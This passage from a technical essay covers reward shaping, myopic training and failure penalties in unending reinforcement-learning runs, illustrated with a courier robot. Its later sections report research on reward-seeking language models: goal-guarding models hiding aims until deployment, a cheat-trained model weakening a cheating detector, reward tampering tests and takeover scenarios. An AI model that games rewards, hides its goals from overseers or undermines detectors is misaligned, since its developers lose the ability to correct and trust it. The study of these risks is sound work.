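Omitting the shaping penalty at a physical reset can be worse, because it can reward failure. Suppose a courier robot that travels fast gets a reward of 2 per step but breaks down once every 100 steps on average. Each breakdown subtracts 120, so fast travel averages 0.8 per step, and careful travel is better at 1 per step. The potential is 50 where the robot usually breaks down and 0 at the depot, where a mechanic puts it back to work. If the software doesn't subtract 50 when the robot is returned to the depot,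 the robot keeps 50 in shaping reward for every breakdown, or 0.5 per step. Fast travel then averages 1.3 and becomes the best policy. To prevent this, the software has to apply shaping to a reset within a continuing run, as it does to any other transition.

### Ties between policies with equal gain

Even a bounded potential without a stray γ can change the bias, which is the usual way to choose between policies with equal gain. As n grows, the extra total Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) tends on average to the policy's Φ̄ minus the potential of the starting state (if necessary, after smoothing out any regular cycle). So

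shaped bias = original bias + Φ̄ − Φ(s)

Shaping can reverse which of two policies has the higher bias, even when both earn 1 per step. Suppose one has a bias of 5 and spends its time where the potential is 0, while the other has a bias of 2 and spends its time where the potential is 10. From a start with a potential of 0, their shaped biases are 5 and 12. A learner that maximizes only gain ranks the two policies equally with or without shaping. The change matters to a designer who relies on the bias to account for everything that happens before the long run, such as the damage a courier does in its first month.

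When a task ends in a permanent final state, the bias equals the total reward, and this formula gives the same condition that Grześ found. Φ̄ is then the potential of the final state, and setting it to zero for every final state removes the difference between policies. A designer can't do this in a continuing task, because it has no final states. Φ̄ would have to be the same for all the tied policies, and checking this would require knowing how often each policy visits each state.

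### Potentials that change during the run

An agent that keeps learning may also keep revising its potentials, for instance by using its latest value estimates. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a review of shaping rewards that change during training, sets out a rule from Devlin and Kudenko that keeps the best policy unchanged under discounting. If Φₖ is the potential in use at step k, the extra reward is

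γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s)

In a continuing task, the potentials must also stay within fixed limits over all states and all time. The rule ensures that, apart from discounting, the agent loses the same amount on leaving a state as it received on arriving. Suppose an unfamiliar street has a potential of 10 when the courier arrives, and the software lowers it to 4 before the courier leaves. If the courier receives 10 and loses 4, it keeps 6. In a single episode this might be a small distortion. In a city where new streets keep opening, the courier can collect the 6 repeatedly, so it is continually rewarded for exploring.

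Many learners store past experience and train on it repeatedly, which makes it easy to mix old and new potentials. Bahrpeyma warns that the proof fails if the software updates the potential of the state a stored step enters but keeps the old potential of the state it leaves. Updating both gives a valid shaping reward for the current potential, but the learner then faces a sequence of slightly different problems, and the theorem doesn't show that it will converge.

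### Advice about actions

Potentials can also depend on the action. *Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Learning Tasks* (Jiang, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2020) uses such potentials to give advice to average-reward learners. The paper describes its method as the first shaping framework for average reward, although Dai and Walter had already covered potentials that depend only on the state.

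The designer writes a rule in a formal language, such as "always stay in the kitchen", and software turns it into a potential Φ(s, a) for taking action a in state s. The potential is highest for actions after which the agent can be certain of never having to break the rule. The extra reward is

F(s, a, s′) = Φ(s′, a*) − Φ(s, a)

where a* is the best action in s′ under the original reward. Let Q*(s, a) be the value of an action in the original task. Theorem 1 of the paper shows that the values Q*(s, a) − Φ(s, a) solve a modified version of the usual equation for action values in the shaped task. The designer can therefore add Φ back to the learned values and choose the action with the highest sum, which is the best action in the original task.

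This is weaker than the result for potentials that depend only on the state. The potentials cancel for the original best policy because it always takes a*. For any other policy, each step leaves a remainder of Φ(s, a*) − Φ(s, a), which may be positive.

Suppose a courier faces the same icy road at every step. Careful travel earns 1 and fast travel earns 0, and the designer encourages careful travel by giving it a potential of 5 and fast travel a potential of 0. The extra reward is 5 − 5 = 0 for careful travel and 5 − 0 = 5 for fast travel. An agent that simply maximised the shaped reward would travel fast, contrary to both the original reward and the designer's advice. In the original task, the values relative to the best gain are 0 for careful travel and −1 for fast travel. With shaping, the agent instead learns values of −5 and −1, and adding back the potentials of 5 and 0 restores the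 right order.

Jiang and colleagues write that "our goal is not to learn the optimal policy" of the shaped task. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) describes the same correction for discounted learners, which adds the potential back to the learned action values. If the potential depends only on the state, the correction raises the values of all actions in a state equally, so their ranking stays the same. But if the potential depends on the action, a method that maximises the shaped reward directly, with no table of action values to correct, loses the guarantee that the best policy is unchanged.

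The formula for F also uses the best action in the original task, which the learner doesn't know at the start, so in practice Jiang and colleagues substitute the learner's current estimate of it. Theorem 1 identifies the right solution but doesn't prove that a learner using its own estimates will reach it.

### Good and bad advice in practice

Jiang and colleagues compared shaping with a plain average-reward learner and with shielding, which blocks every action that would go against the advice. In one task, a cleaning robot in a small simulated building was advised to always stay in the kitchen. When rubbish appeared only there, shielding did well from the start and shaping soon caught up, while the plain learner took much longer. When rubbish also appeared in the corridor, the shaped robot learned to sweep there too, but the shielded robot never found the corridor rubbish.

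In a second task, the advice was to keep a person in sight, since people tend to leave rubbish behind. When the person was the only source of rubbish, shielding was clearly better than shaping, because the two learners without a shield kept trying random actions throughout training, and losing sight of the person hurt their performance. When rubbish also appeared in the corridor, the best policy was to stay there and let the person go, and only the shielded robot could not learn this.

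A third test required the agent to balance a pole on a moving cart. The researchers removed the usual ending, so the agent had to swing the pole back up whenever it fell. The agent earned reward only while the cart was within 2.4 units of the centre, and the plain learner failed to keep it there in most trials. Accurate advice about this range helped both shielding and shaping. When the advice gave the limit as 2 units, shielding restricted the cart too much and earned less reward than shaping.

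These results support shaping as a way to use advice that may be wrong, but they also show why it can't enforce a safety rule. A shaped agent ignores the advice whenever doing so earns more of the original reward, so a designer who must keep the agent away from the canal needs the shield. Jiang and colleagues point out that the discouraged actions in their tasks were not inherently unsafe.

Every task in these experiments also let the agent recover. When a task has episodes or recovery is easy, bad advice slows learning. In an unending run with a trap, a badly chosen potential could lead the courier along the edge of the canal, and it might fall in before it had enough experience to correct the advice. The best policy would still be unchanged, but the courier could no longer follow it after falling in.

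### Bonuses for novelty

Many current agents get extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states, which helps when the real reward is rare. These bonuses are not differences in potential, and agents can exploit them. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents with a common novelty bonus tend to seek out risky situations, which researchers call "dancing with skulls". Several methods convert such bonuses into a form that preserves the best policy, and Bahrpeyma's review sorts these methods by whether they need episodes.

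Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation (PBIM) adds bonuses to the reward as they arise, then cancels them all with a deduction on the last step of the episode. An unending run has no last step, so the bonuses are never cancelled and PBIM's guarantee doesn't carry over. Even a long episode causes trouble, because the deduction is discounted more than the earlier bonuses and so must be larger to cancel them. With γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 given a thousand steps before the end requires a deduction of about 23,000.

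Generalized Reward Matching (GRM) lets the designer spread the deductions over later steps. Its proof requires the deductions to cancel every bonus in full by the end of the episode, so it too covers only episodic tasks. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests a version that deducts each bonus after a fixed delay or at the end of the episode, whichever comes first.

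The fixed delay alone could probably work in an unending run. With a delay of 100 steps, only the last 100 bonuses have yet to be cancelled at any time. If the bonuses are bounded, the uncancelled amount vanishes under discounting and averages to zero without it, just as a bounded potential does. At γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 would take a deduction of about 2.7 after the delay. This extension follows from the telescoping argument, not from the published theorem.

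Another method, Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping, reduces the bonus to zero before training ends and needs a final period of training on the real reward alone. A designer could schedule the reduction by steps instead of episodes, but once the bonus reached zero, it would no longer help a courier that had to explore again when the city changed.

Forbes and colleagues propose Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping, or ADOPS, which does not require episodes. The agent estimates future real reward and future bonuses separately, and adjusts a bonus only if it would change which action is best. Suppose one action is worth 10 in real reward with no bonus, and another is worth 8 with an immediate bonus of 5 and none later. The bonus would make the second action look better, by 13 to 10. ADOPS cuts the bonus to just under 2, which still encourages the agent to explore but leaves the first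 action ahead. If a bonus would make one of the best actions look worse, ADOPS raises the bonus.

The guarantee depends on those estimates. The ideal version uses the true values, but a real learner has only approximations, which are least accurate early on. Bahrpeyma adds that the proof for the practical version assumes the training algorithm follows only stable policies once it has converged. A courier that must keep adapting to closed bridges and new streets may never converge, so removing episodes doesn't by itself extend the guarantee to continual learning. The review defines its general setting with a discount factor below 1, and ADOPS uses discounted values, so an average-reward version would need its own proof.

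In *Montezuma's Revenge*, ADOPS did better than the novelty bonus alone, while none of the three earlier methods did, although all of them preserve the best policy in theory. This result shows that ADOPS can help an agent explore over long stretches, but the game has episodes, so only the proof supports using ADOPS in a task without an end.

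## Whether short-sighted training still produces short-sighted agents

Potential-based shaping preserves an agent's incentives, whereas a short horizon should remove some of them. MONA and the boxed agent both rely on myopia, or indifference to anything after a set horizon. A designer can easily write a myopic objective, which counts no reward after the horizon. It is harder to make the training process myopic, so that nothing after the horizon influences how training changes the agent. Even a myopic process may produce an agent that cares about the distant future, because different goals can lead to the same behaviour during training.

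*Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay on short-sighted (myopic) agents, describes a button that gives an agent 1 reward in the current episode but reduces its reward by 10 in the next. A myopic agent that seeks reward presses it every time, so it earns −9 in every episode after the first, while never pressing would earn it 0. A designer who wants myopia should welcome this result, because an agent that leaves the button alone is giving up reward now to get more later. An agent that behaved well in training to gain power afterwards would be doing the same.

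### Two meanings of "episode"

Calling a stretch of training an episode does not limit what the training encourages, so Carlsmith uses two terms. An intuitive episode is any natural-seeming stretch with a reward at its end, such as a game of chess or a chatbot's conversation with one user. The incentivized episode is the period after an action over which training directly punishes a model for ignoring the action's consequences. If training ran from 1 January to 1 July 2023, no update to the model could have depended on anything later, so the incentivized episode was at most six months long and may have been much shorter.

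This definition doesn't mention a reset, so it also applies to continuing tasks. The courier's incentivized episode is at most 25 steps long if no update ever depends on an action's effects more than 25 steps later. But if the courier keeps learning on the job, the incentivized episode can be as long as the run so far, so its maximum length grows every day.

The episode a designer defines often matches the incentivized episode, because designers tend to end episodes where the environment resets or where one stretch can't affect the next. In Carlsmith's example of how the two can differ, an agent chooses each day between taking a reward of 1 for itself and giving a reward of 10 to the next day's agent. The designer calls each day an episode. If training pushes the agent to give, the incentivized episode is longer than a day.

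Language models, for example, produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and their early training scores each prediction. But this training also encourages a model to do calculations at one token that help it predict later ones, so it would be a mistake to treat each token as a separate episode. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2026) describes a method that extends the incentives on purpose, by training agents across episodes so that they explore and pursue long-term reward.

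*Fitness-Seekers*, an analysis by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines an episode as a set of actions that share a reward, which need not match a single transcript. If a model does a job and then earns a separate reward for confessing honestly to any cheating, the job and the confession are different episodes, even if both are in the same transcript. Actions from several transcripts form one episode if they share a reward.

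An overseer can also reward an action for consequences that haven't happened yet. If an overseer could perfectly predict how many gold coins an action would eventually bring, rewarding it immediately would produce the same updates as waiting for the coins. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith leaves predicted consequences out of the incentivized episode, but warns that rewarding them is one way for short episodes to produce an agent with long-range aims. MONA's approval reward depends on such predictions.

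### A game against one's past self

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether training with a myopic objective really ignores later rewards. Their agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if they cooperate. The other player is the agent's own past self, so the reward depends on its present action and its last one:

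| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| **Defected last time** | −1/2 | −1 |
| **Cooperated last time** | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting raises the agent's current reward by 1/2 and lowers its next reward by 1, whatever it did on the previous step. An agent that always defects averages −1/2 per step, and one that always cooperates averages 0. With discounting, cooperating gives a higher return if γ is above 1/2. The researchers set γ to 0, so an agent passes the test by defecting. The agent's last action carries over to the next step, which makes the game a small continuing task with an intuitive episode of one step.

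Agents trained by a plain policy gradient method, which makes actions more likely if they earn more reward, passed the test by learning to defect. Each agent had one adjustable number, which set its probability of defecting. For any given value of that number, the agent's last action and its present one are independent random draws, so defecting earns 1/2 more reward than cooperating on average.

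Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the size of each update. Every learner still had γ = 0, and selection depended only on reward at the last step of the interval. Yet agents in large populations often learned to cooperate, especially when the intervals were short.

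### How later rewards got in

One explanation is that selection takes into account rewards over a longer span than the updates do. Suppose the interval between selections is ten steps. A learner that cooperates on the ninth step earns 1 more on the tenth than it would have earned after defecting, so selection is more likely to copy it. To isolate this effect, the researchers replaced population-based training with an outer learning process that adjusted the agent to maximise its total reward over the interval. Cooperation then appeared only when the interval was longer than one step.

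But population-based training produced cooperation even with intervals of a single step. The likely cause is a correlation between past and present actions. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, so it tends to earn 0, while a habitual defector earns −1/2.

Suppose five learners are all cooperating, selection happens after every step, and there is no other learning. One learner switches to defecting and earns 1/2, so selection replaces another learner with a copy of it. The copy also earns 1/2 on its first step. After that, every defection follows another and earns −1/2, less than the cooperators' 0. Selection then starts replacing the defectors, and within a few steps all five learners are cooperating again.

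Correlation can also mislead a single learner. With γ = 0, Q-learning estimates the average immediate reward of each action. If the learner's previous action were equally likely to be cooperating or defecting, the averages would be 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating. But the learner usually repeats the action it currently rates higher. While it mostly cooperates, its occasional random defections earn 1/2, which raises its estimate for defecting. Once it switches to defecting, most defections follow other defections and earn −1/2, so the estimate falls and the learner returns to cooperating.

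Krueger and colleagues show five such runs, and in three of them the agent cooperated about 80–90% of the time. These five belong to a larger set of 30 runs, of which 10 failed the test. The failures persisted in runs of 50,000 steps. However, the researchers had to arrange the starting conditions by setting each agent's last action to cooperation and giving it an invented memory of defecting after a defection and losing 1/2. Without this kind of start, Q-learning always learned to defect. The experiment therefore shows that setting γ to 0 doesn't guarantee a myopic training process, but it gives little reason to expect this failure in ordinary use.

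A true reset before every step would have prevented both problems. If the environment replaced the agent's last action with a random one, earlier cooperation would bring no later benefit and would not help the learner predict its present reward. In a continuing task, the designer has to break these links between past actions and later rewards another way.

### Moving learners between environments

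Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping, which trains several learners, each in its own copy of the environment, and moves each learner to a different copy after every step. When a learner cooperates, the benefit goes to the next learner to arrive in that copy. Each learner's reward depends on what a different learner did, which also weakens the correlation between its own past and present actions.

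In the prisoner's dilemma, context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen with plain policy gradients. All 30 Q-learning runs passed the test. The main exception was population-based training with ten learners and intervals of one step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

The method did not work in a simulated news service. At each step, a recommender predicted which of ten kinds of article a user would click and put one at the top. Seeing an article increased the user's interest in its topic, and users who liked the top article became more likely to return. The recommender could therefore become more accurate by predicting better or by making its audience more predictable. Krueger and colleagues trained 20 recommenders at a time, with and without population-based training, which selected the most accurate recommenders every ten steps. This selection improved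 accuracy, but it also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. The extra change appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate.

Context swapping didn't noticeably reduce the change in users. Without population-based training, it mainly hampered learning. Krueger and colleagues think the method was unsuitable because the 20 audiences started out the same but changed in different ways, so the best recommendations for one were no longer the best for another.

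The same problem would affect many unending tasks. A delivery company could rotate twenty couriers through twenty similar towns, so that no courier benefited from its own long-range schemes. But without resets the towns would become less alike, partly because of what the couriers had done there. The couriers would then need local knowledge, which rotation would make harder to acquire. A company with one courier in one city couldn't use the method.

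No one seems to have directly replicated the past-self game with language models. The closest result is in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), which found that reinforcement learning tends to lead language models to poor outcomes in social dilemmas. The researchers had to adapt a special algorithm to get cooperation that greedy agents couldn't exploit. This fits the earlier finding that plain policy gradients favour defection, but a model's behaviour towards other players doesn't show how it would treat its own future.

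### Long-range goals from short-range training

Even if no training update depends on events after the horizon, the agent may learn a goal that extends beyond it. Carlsmith imagines training a model to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes. The model might instead learn the goal of collecting as many coins as possible over all time. If both goals lead to the same behaviour during those ten minutes, training doesn't directly favour either one. It might even produce the longer-term goal because that goal is simpler in some way. Carlsmith compares this with evolution, which has run for only a few billion years but has produced some people who care about what happens trillions of years from now.

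A model with a short-range goal may also behave as if it looked further ahead. *Open Problems with Myopia* considers an agent that expects its earlier selves to have reasoned as it does. If it presses the button, it concludes that its predecessor pressed too, so it expects −9. If it refrains, it expects 0. It refrains because it treats its own choice as evidence of what its earlier self did, not to benefit its later self. The Q-learner behaved similarly without any reasoning, because its present action was correlated with its last one.

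The essay's other example is an agent that doesn't know what step it is on. Pressing the button still earns 1, but now takes 10 from every agent after step 1,000. If the agent thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it has already passed that step, it expects to lose more than it gains by pressing. A commenter later argued that, given suitable training environments, policy gradients would train reward-seeking agents to stop cooperating in prisoner's dilemmas. The commenter was less confident that training would remove the effect of an agent's uncertainty about its position.

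The length of the episode may affect which goals a model learns. Carlsmith argues that training on month-long episodes doesn't directly push a model to care about anything after the month. If the model gives up reward within the month for something later, training penalises it. But he thinks longer episodes make long-range goals somewhat more likely, because they give the model more practice at predicting and planning for distant consequences.

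Very long tasks may tempt developers to train for long-range goals on purpose. A company that wants a model to maximise next year's profit can't wait a year after each action to see the result, so it may reward actions that evaluators think are likely to raise profit. The model might then learn to please the evaluators or come to care about long-term profit. Carlsmith points out that evaluators who see only the early steps may be unable to tell which long-range goal they are teaching. For example, they might not notice that a plan for profit would also cause great harm after three years.

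### Which reward a model might seek

Researchers have begun to measure whether language models pursue reward itself. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, define reward-seeking as a tendency to change behaviour according to what the model believes is rewarded by its grader, meaning whatever scores its work. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewarded a certain coding style while the company's leadership preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. If the first copy used the style 80% of the time and the second 20%, the gap would be 60 percentage points in favour of the grader's preference.

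The researchers applied this test to successive versions of an OpenAI model, saved during reinforcement learning and before safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow as training went on. In a separate check, a model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward had a gap of 86 points, against 33 for the same model without that training. Beliefs about what the grader rewarded also affected honesty in a task where the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish the job. These beliefs had a much larger effect on whether the late version kept its promise than on whether the early version did.

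These results don't show how far ahead the models look. One kind of reward-seeker, called on-episode, wants reward only in its current episode. Another, called beyond-episode, wants reward for every copy of the model, now and later. Carlsmith notes that if an AI takeover is at least six months away, an on-episode reward-seeker with shorter episodes has no reason to support it, and would even report other AIs' plans if doing so earned it reward. A beyond-episode reward-seeker might start preparing for the takeover.

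In 2026, researchers debated whether training is more likely to produce models that seek reward only within the current episode or also beyond it. One argument for beyond-episode seeking is that, even before reinforcement learning, models learn from text that usually refers to an AI by a single name, as if all its copies were one individual. Developers also often train a consistent character. A model that starts to seek reward may therefore count other copies' rewards as its own, and so seek reward beyond its own episode. A little evidence for this comes from a model that researchers had built to cheat for reward. When asked to write instructions for a program that would detect such cheating, it tried to weaken them, although nobody would use that program in its current episode.

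If training episodes affect one another, reinforcement learning discourages models from looking beyond their own episode. A model that hides its cheating so that later copies can use the same trick gets less reward when developers reward honest confessions. On a shared codebase, a model that neglects its own task to help another copy also loses reward if each task is scored separately. Trying to alter the training environment for later episodes wastes effort and may be punished.

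This pressure may turn the model into an on-episode reward-seeker. The change might be small, since the model would still pursue reward and would only narrow its idea of whose reward counts. Alternatively, the model may learn goal-guarding, behaving as training demands to keep its long-range goal intact. Goal-guarding takes extra reasoning and creates more chances for serious mistakes, such as wrongly concluding that training is over. But a goal-guarding model is more likely to pass developers' safety tests, because it has a reason to hide its aims until deployment.

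If training episodes are fully isolated, far-sighted and short-sighted reward-seekers may behave identically, so a goal that extends beyond the episode can survive training without the agent having to hide it. If episodes affect one another, training can penalise long-range schemes, but those schemes can also succeed. In an unending task, whether training produces a short-sighted agent depends on whether updates ignore later benefits, as plain policy gradients did in the past-self game.

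Researchers who compared these pressures in 2026 tentatively put 55% on near-future reward-seekers being on-episode, 25% on their being beyond-episode and guarding their goals, and 20% on their being beyond-episode without guarding them. They favoured the on-episode kind mainly because they expected near-future models to be poor at guarding their goals, to have a flexible sense of self and to train in episodes that affect one another at least a little.

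### Fitness-seekers

Redwood Research treats reward-seekers as one kind of fitness-seeker. A fitness-seeker wants, as an end in itself, to do well in the process that decides which behaviour survives training and reaches deployment, or something closely tied to that. Besides on-episode reward, it might want the highest return for its current action alone, or to influence what the AI does after deployment, even if that means getting less reward.

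When a model gets a single reward at the end of an episode, every action in that episode has the same return. A model that cares only about its current action then behaves just like one that cares about the whole episode. In a continuing task, rewards arrive throughout the run. Redwood notes that "reward on the episode" has no clear meaning in that case, but the return of an action still does:

Gₜ = Rₜ + γGₜ₊₁

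Here Gₜ is the return that training credits to the action at step t. Redwood expects that models that optimize for one action at a time might be safer, since no single action is enough for a takeover and the separate actions might not serve a common plan. The second of these advantages largely disappears in an unending run with ordinary discounting. By the equation, the return for the action at step t ranks everything from step t + 1 onwards exactly as the next action's return does. Each action can therefore leave the rest of a plan to later actions, and together they can carry out a long one. With γ = 0, an action's return does not depend on what follows.

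An on-episode reward-seeker is more dangerous if it believes its episode is long. A model that gets its reward after building one test environment has little time to take over. But if a model regards its entire deployment as one episode, taking over might be the best way to earn reward. A lack of resets could encourage that belief even if every training update covered only a short period.

Developers may be able to identify an on-episode reward-seeker with what Carlsmith and Redwood call an honest test, in which developers put the model in an isolated system, give it real control over its reward and see whether it sets the reward to the maximum. A model that cares only about the current episode has no reason to hold back, even if it knows that the developers will then refuse to deploy it. The test works only if the model believes that its control is real. A model that wants influence after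 deployment would probably behave well to avoid being found out. Redwood warns that developers who keep training against the misbehaviour they notice may end up with models that want this later influence.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, a follow-up, describes many fitness-seekers as selfish, easy to notice at first and easy to satisfy. Many also place little weight on events years away. Developers might therefore satisfy such a model's preferences in return for good behaviour. *Early-stage empirical work on "spillway motivations"* reports first attempts to give models an easily satisfied preference for scoring well on the current task, so that flawed rewards do less damage. But Redwood doesn't expect short-range goals to stay stable during a long deployment, partly because a longer-range goal might spread between copies of a model through shared memory.

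### How strong the evidence is

A sceptic can reply that there is little direct evidence of far-sightedness arising without an incentive for it. In the past-self game, cooperation came from selection, from an outer learning process that counted later rewards, or from a correlation that had to be started artificially. The model that weakened a cheating detector had been built to cheat. Højmark and colleagues' measure of reward-seeking doesn't distinguish a model that seeks the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to reach a later goal. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a list by researchers who worked on that study, says current reward-seeking is probably of the first kind.

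According to the same list, this evidence can't settle the matter because no established test can yet separate the two kinds of reward-seeker. The researchers suggest changing what a model believes about its graders' power over its long-term goals. If the model tries harder to please graders it believes have that power, it is probably seeking approval for the sake of those goals. Until someone runs such tests successfully, the lack of evidence for hidden long-range goals gives only limited reassurance.

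The sceptic's argument also applies only where the incentive is actually absent. Suppose the courier's owner trains several versions with a 25-step horizon, runs each for six months and keeps the most profitable. The training updates don't depend on anything after step 25, but the owner's choice does, so the owner is more likely to keep a version whose habits happen to raise profits later. Carlsmith expects this outer selection to exert much weaker pressure than direct training in some cases. With only a few versions to choose from, the owner would be unlikely to find an elaborate scheme by chance, but over an unending run the owner can repeat the selection many times.

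Before deployment, the owner could give the courier a choice like the one in the past-self game, with a small gain now and a larger loss later. If the courier starts turning down the gain during training, something in the process is probably rewarding it for later results. If it keeps taking the gain, the result is harder to interpret, because a courier that recognised the test and wanted to protect its goals would take the gain too.

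## Whether a penalty for failure still deters

A penalty for failure is meant to outweigh an agent's reason to do harm, whereas short-sighted training is meant to remove that reason. How much the agent loses by failing depends on what happens to it afterwards, and this changes when a designer moves from episodes to an unending run.

### Solving the courier's problem

Careful travel earns the courier robot 1 per step, and fast travel earns 2 with a 1% chance of a breakdown. Suppose that a breakdown ends the run and brings a terminal penalty P. A fast step gains an extra 1 immediately. One time in a hundred, it costs the courier P and all its later careful earnings, which are worth γ/(1 − γ). Careful travel is therefore best if

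0.01 × [P + γ/(1 − γ)] > 1, or P > 100 − γ/(1 − γ)

The penalty has to exceed 91 at γ = 0.9 but only 1 at γ = 0.99. At slightly higher values of γ, the courier needs no penalty.

Now suppose a mechanic puts the courier back to work on the next step, and P is the penalty for each reset. The courier keeps its later earnings, so the penalty now deters fast travel if 0.01 × P > 1, or P > 100, whatever the discount factor. Average reward gives the same answer, because the courier then earns 2 − 0.01P per step by traveling fast and 1 by traveling carefully.

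When a breakdown ended the run, the courier lost 99 in earnings at γ = 0.99, which acted as a penalty, so the designer had to add only 1 to reach 100. Resetting the courier instead of ending the run removes that loss. If a designer found that a penalty of 5 worked well in episodes and kept it for a continuing task, the courier would always travel fast and break down about once every 100 steps.

Slow repairs restore some of the lost deterrent. If the courier spends k steps in the workshop without reward after each breakdown, care gives a higher average reward when the penalty P is above 100 − k, so a repair longer than 100 steps is enough without any penalty. A discounted learner gives the same repair less weight. At γ = 0.9, even 100 steps in the workshop reduce the courier's discounted reward by only about 9, so the penalty still has to exceed 91.

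Discounting also weakens the penalty when failure is delayed. Suppose fast travel damages an axle, which breaks ten steps later. The immediate gain is not discounted, so at γ = 0.9 the reset penalty must exceed 100/0.9¹⁰, or about 287, to deter fast travel. Under average reward, the threshold is still 100. Average reward is therefore the safer objective for failures that keep recurring.

### Falls by simulated robots

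Wan and colleagues trained four algorithms on five walking or running robots, with a penalty of 10 for each fall or flip. In one version of each task, the learner counted rewards only up to the next reset, and in the other it also counted the rewards that came afterwards. In most cases, counting the later rewards led to more resets and a higher reward rate. With those rewards counted, the penalty was too small to deter a humanoid trained with soft actor-critic from falling. It fell about 1.4 times in 10,000 steps when trained without the later rewards and about 164 times when trained with them, while its reward per step rose from 6.16 to 8.01.

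A higher reset penalty often solved the problem. With a penalty of 1, the same algorithm's humanoid fell about 215 times in 10,000 steps. With a penalty of 100, it fell about twice, and its reward before subtracting penalties was almost as high. The higher penalty reduced the average number of resets in 15 of the 20 combinations of robot and algorithm, though many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. One algorithm's simulated ant flipped over more often at the higher penalty, 29 times instead of 21, and its reward was about a third lower. An algorithm may therefore fail to learn to avoid resets even when the penalty makes avoiding them the best policy. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* reports that performance can also depend significantly on which step of the run carries the reset penalty.

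Zhang and Ross (2021), in *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion*, use resets to train robots on average reward. When a robot falls, their algorithm, ATRPO, applies a penalty of 100 and continues the run from a random starting state. They write that this does not change the underlying goal, which is to run as fast as possible without falling. The courier example shows that this is true only if the penalty is large enough, and it seems to have been large enough in their main test. In ten runs of up to 10,000 steps, a humanoid trained with ATRPO never fell. A humanoid trained with the discounted algorithm on which ATRPO builds, at its best discount factor of 0.95, fell in every run, half the time within 453 steps. The discounted algorithm gives little weight to a fall that comes long after a risky stride, which may explain part of the difference, but the experiment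 did not test this cause separately.

### Adding a constant to every reward

If runs can end, the penalty a designer needs also depends on the general level of rewards. Adding a constant c to every step's reward makes it more valuable to stay in operation, and the condition for careful travel becomes

P > 100 − (1 + c)γ/(1 − γ)

Suppose the designer subtracts 2 from every reward, so that careful travel earns −1 and fast travel earns 0. At γ = 0.99, the threshold rises from 1 to 199. The careful courier now loses reward at every step, so ending the run improves its total, and the penalty must also cancel that benefit.

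If the courier goes back to work after each breakdown, the constant shifts every policy's total by the same amount, as in reward centering, so the threshold stays at 100.

Many designers use such a constant to discourage falls, often without calling it a penalty. Standard walking tasks pay an "alive bonus" for every step the robot stays up. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) removed this bonus from its test tasks because the bonus implicitly encodes the safety objective. In *SafeExplorer* (2026), the main experiments with the four-legged Go1 robot set the explicit penalty for a fall to 0. The robot's reward never drops below zero and includes a bonus for staying healthy, so when a fall ends the run, the robot loses everything it would have earned later. If it were back on its feet at the next step, it would lose only one step's reward.

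Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove an extreme version of this result. They study AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment, and some related agents. These agents' world-models may give the possible next observations a total probability of less than 1. They interpret the shortfall as the chance that the agent dies, meaning that it observes nothing more and stops acting. They prove that, for an agent that maximises expected reward, dying is equivalent to entering a state where the reward is 0 forever.

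An agent that knows its environment and receives only non-negative rewards then avoids any action that leads to certain death, provided that some other action has a value above zero. If all its rewards are negative, it chooses certain death whenever it can. Subtracting 1 from every reward, so that rewards range from −1 to 0 instead of 0 to 1, can therefore turn a self-preserving agent into a suicidal one. If the designer instead models death as an ordinary state and shifts its reward along with all the others, the agent's choices stay the same. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) studies the interpretation of missing probability as death for agents with more general goals.

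Martin and colleagues also consider AIXI, an agent that has to learn what its environment is like. The longer AIXI survives, the more strongly it believes that its actions are safe, even if each one carries a real risk of death. The only evidence against this belief would be its own death, from which it can't learn.

A terminal penalty has the same weakness in a single run. The agent receives it at most once, when it has no future decisions left to improve. The penalty can deter only an agent that already expects it, from earlier episodes, a simulator or a model of the world. The agent built by Thomas and colleagues learns a model of its environment and practises on short futures the model predicts, so it can take the penalty for a crash into account before it has crashed. A penalty followed by a reset is easier to learn from, because the courier returns to work afterwards.

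### A harm that happens only once

Resets and reset costs deal with failures that recur. Suppose instead that the courier can smash through a garden wall to open a shortcut, which raises its pay from 1 to 1.1 per step for good. The designer charges P for breaking the wall. The courier pays this once and collects the extra 0.1 on every later step, so the penalty deters it only if

P > 0.1γ/(1 − γ)

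To deter the courier, the penalty P must exceed 9.9 at γ = 0.99 and about 1,000 at γ = 0.9999. Under average reward, no finite penalty is enough. If P is one million, the courier needs ten million steps to recover its loss, but its average reward is still 1.1 per step, compared with 1 for leaving the wall alone.

The table gives the smallest penalty that deters the courier in each case.

| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.9999 | Average reward |
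|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Breakdown ends the run** | 91 | 1 | none needed | none needed |
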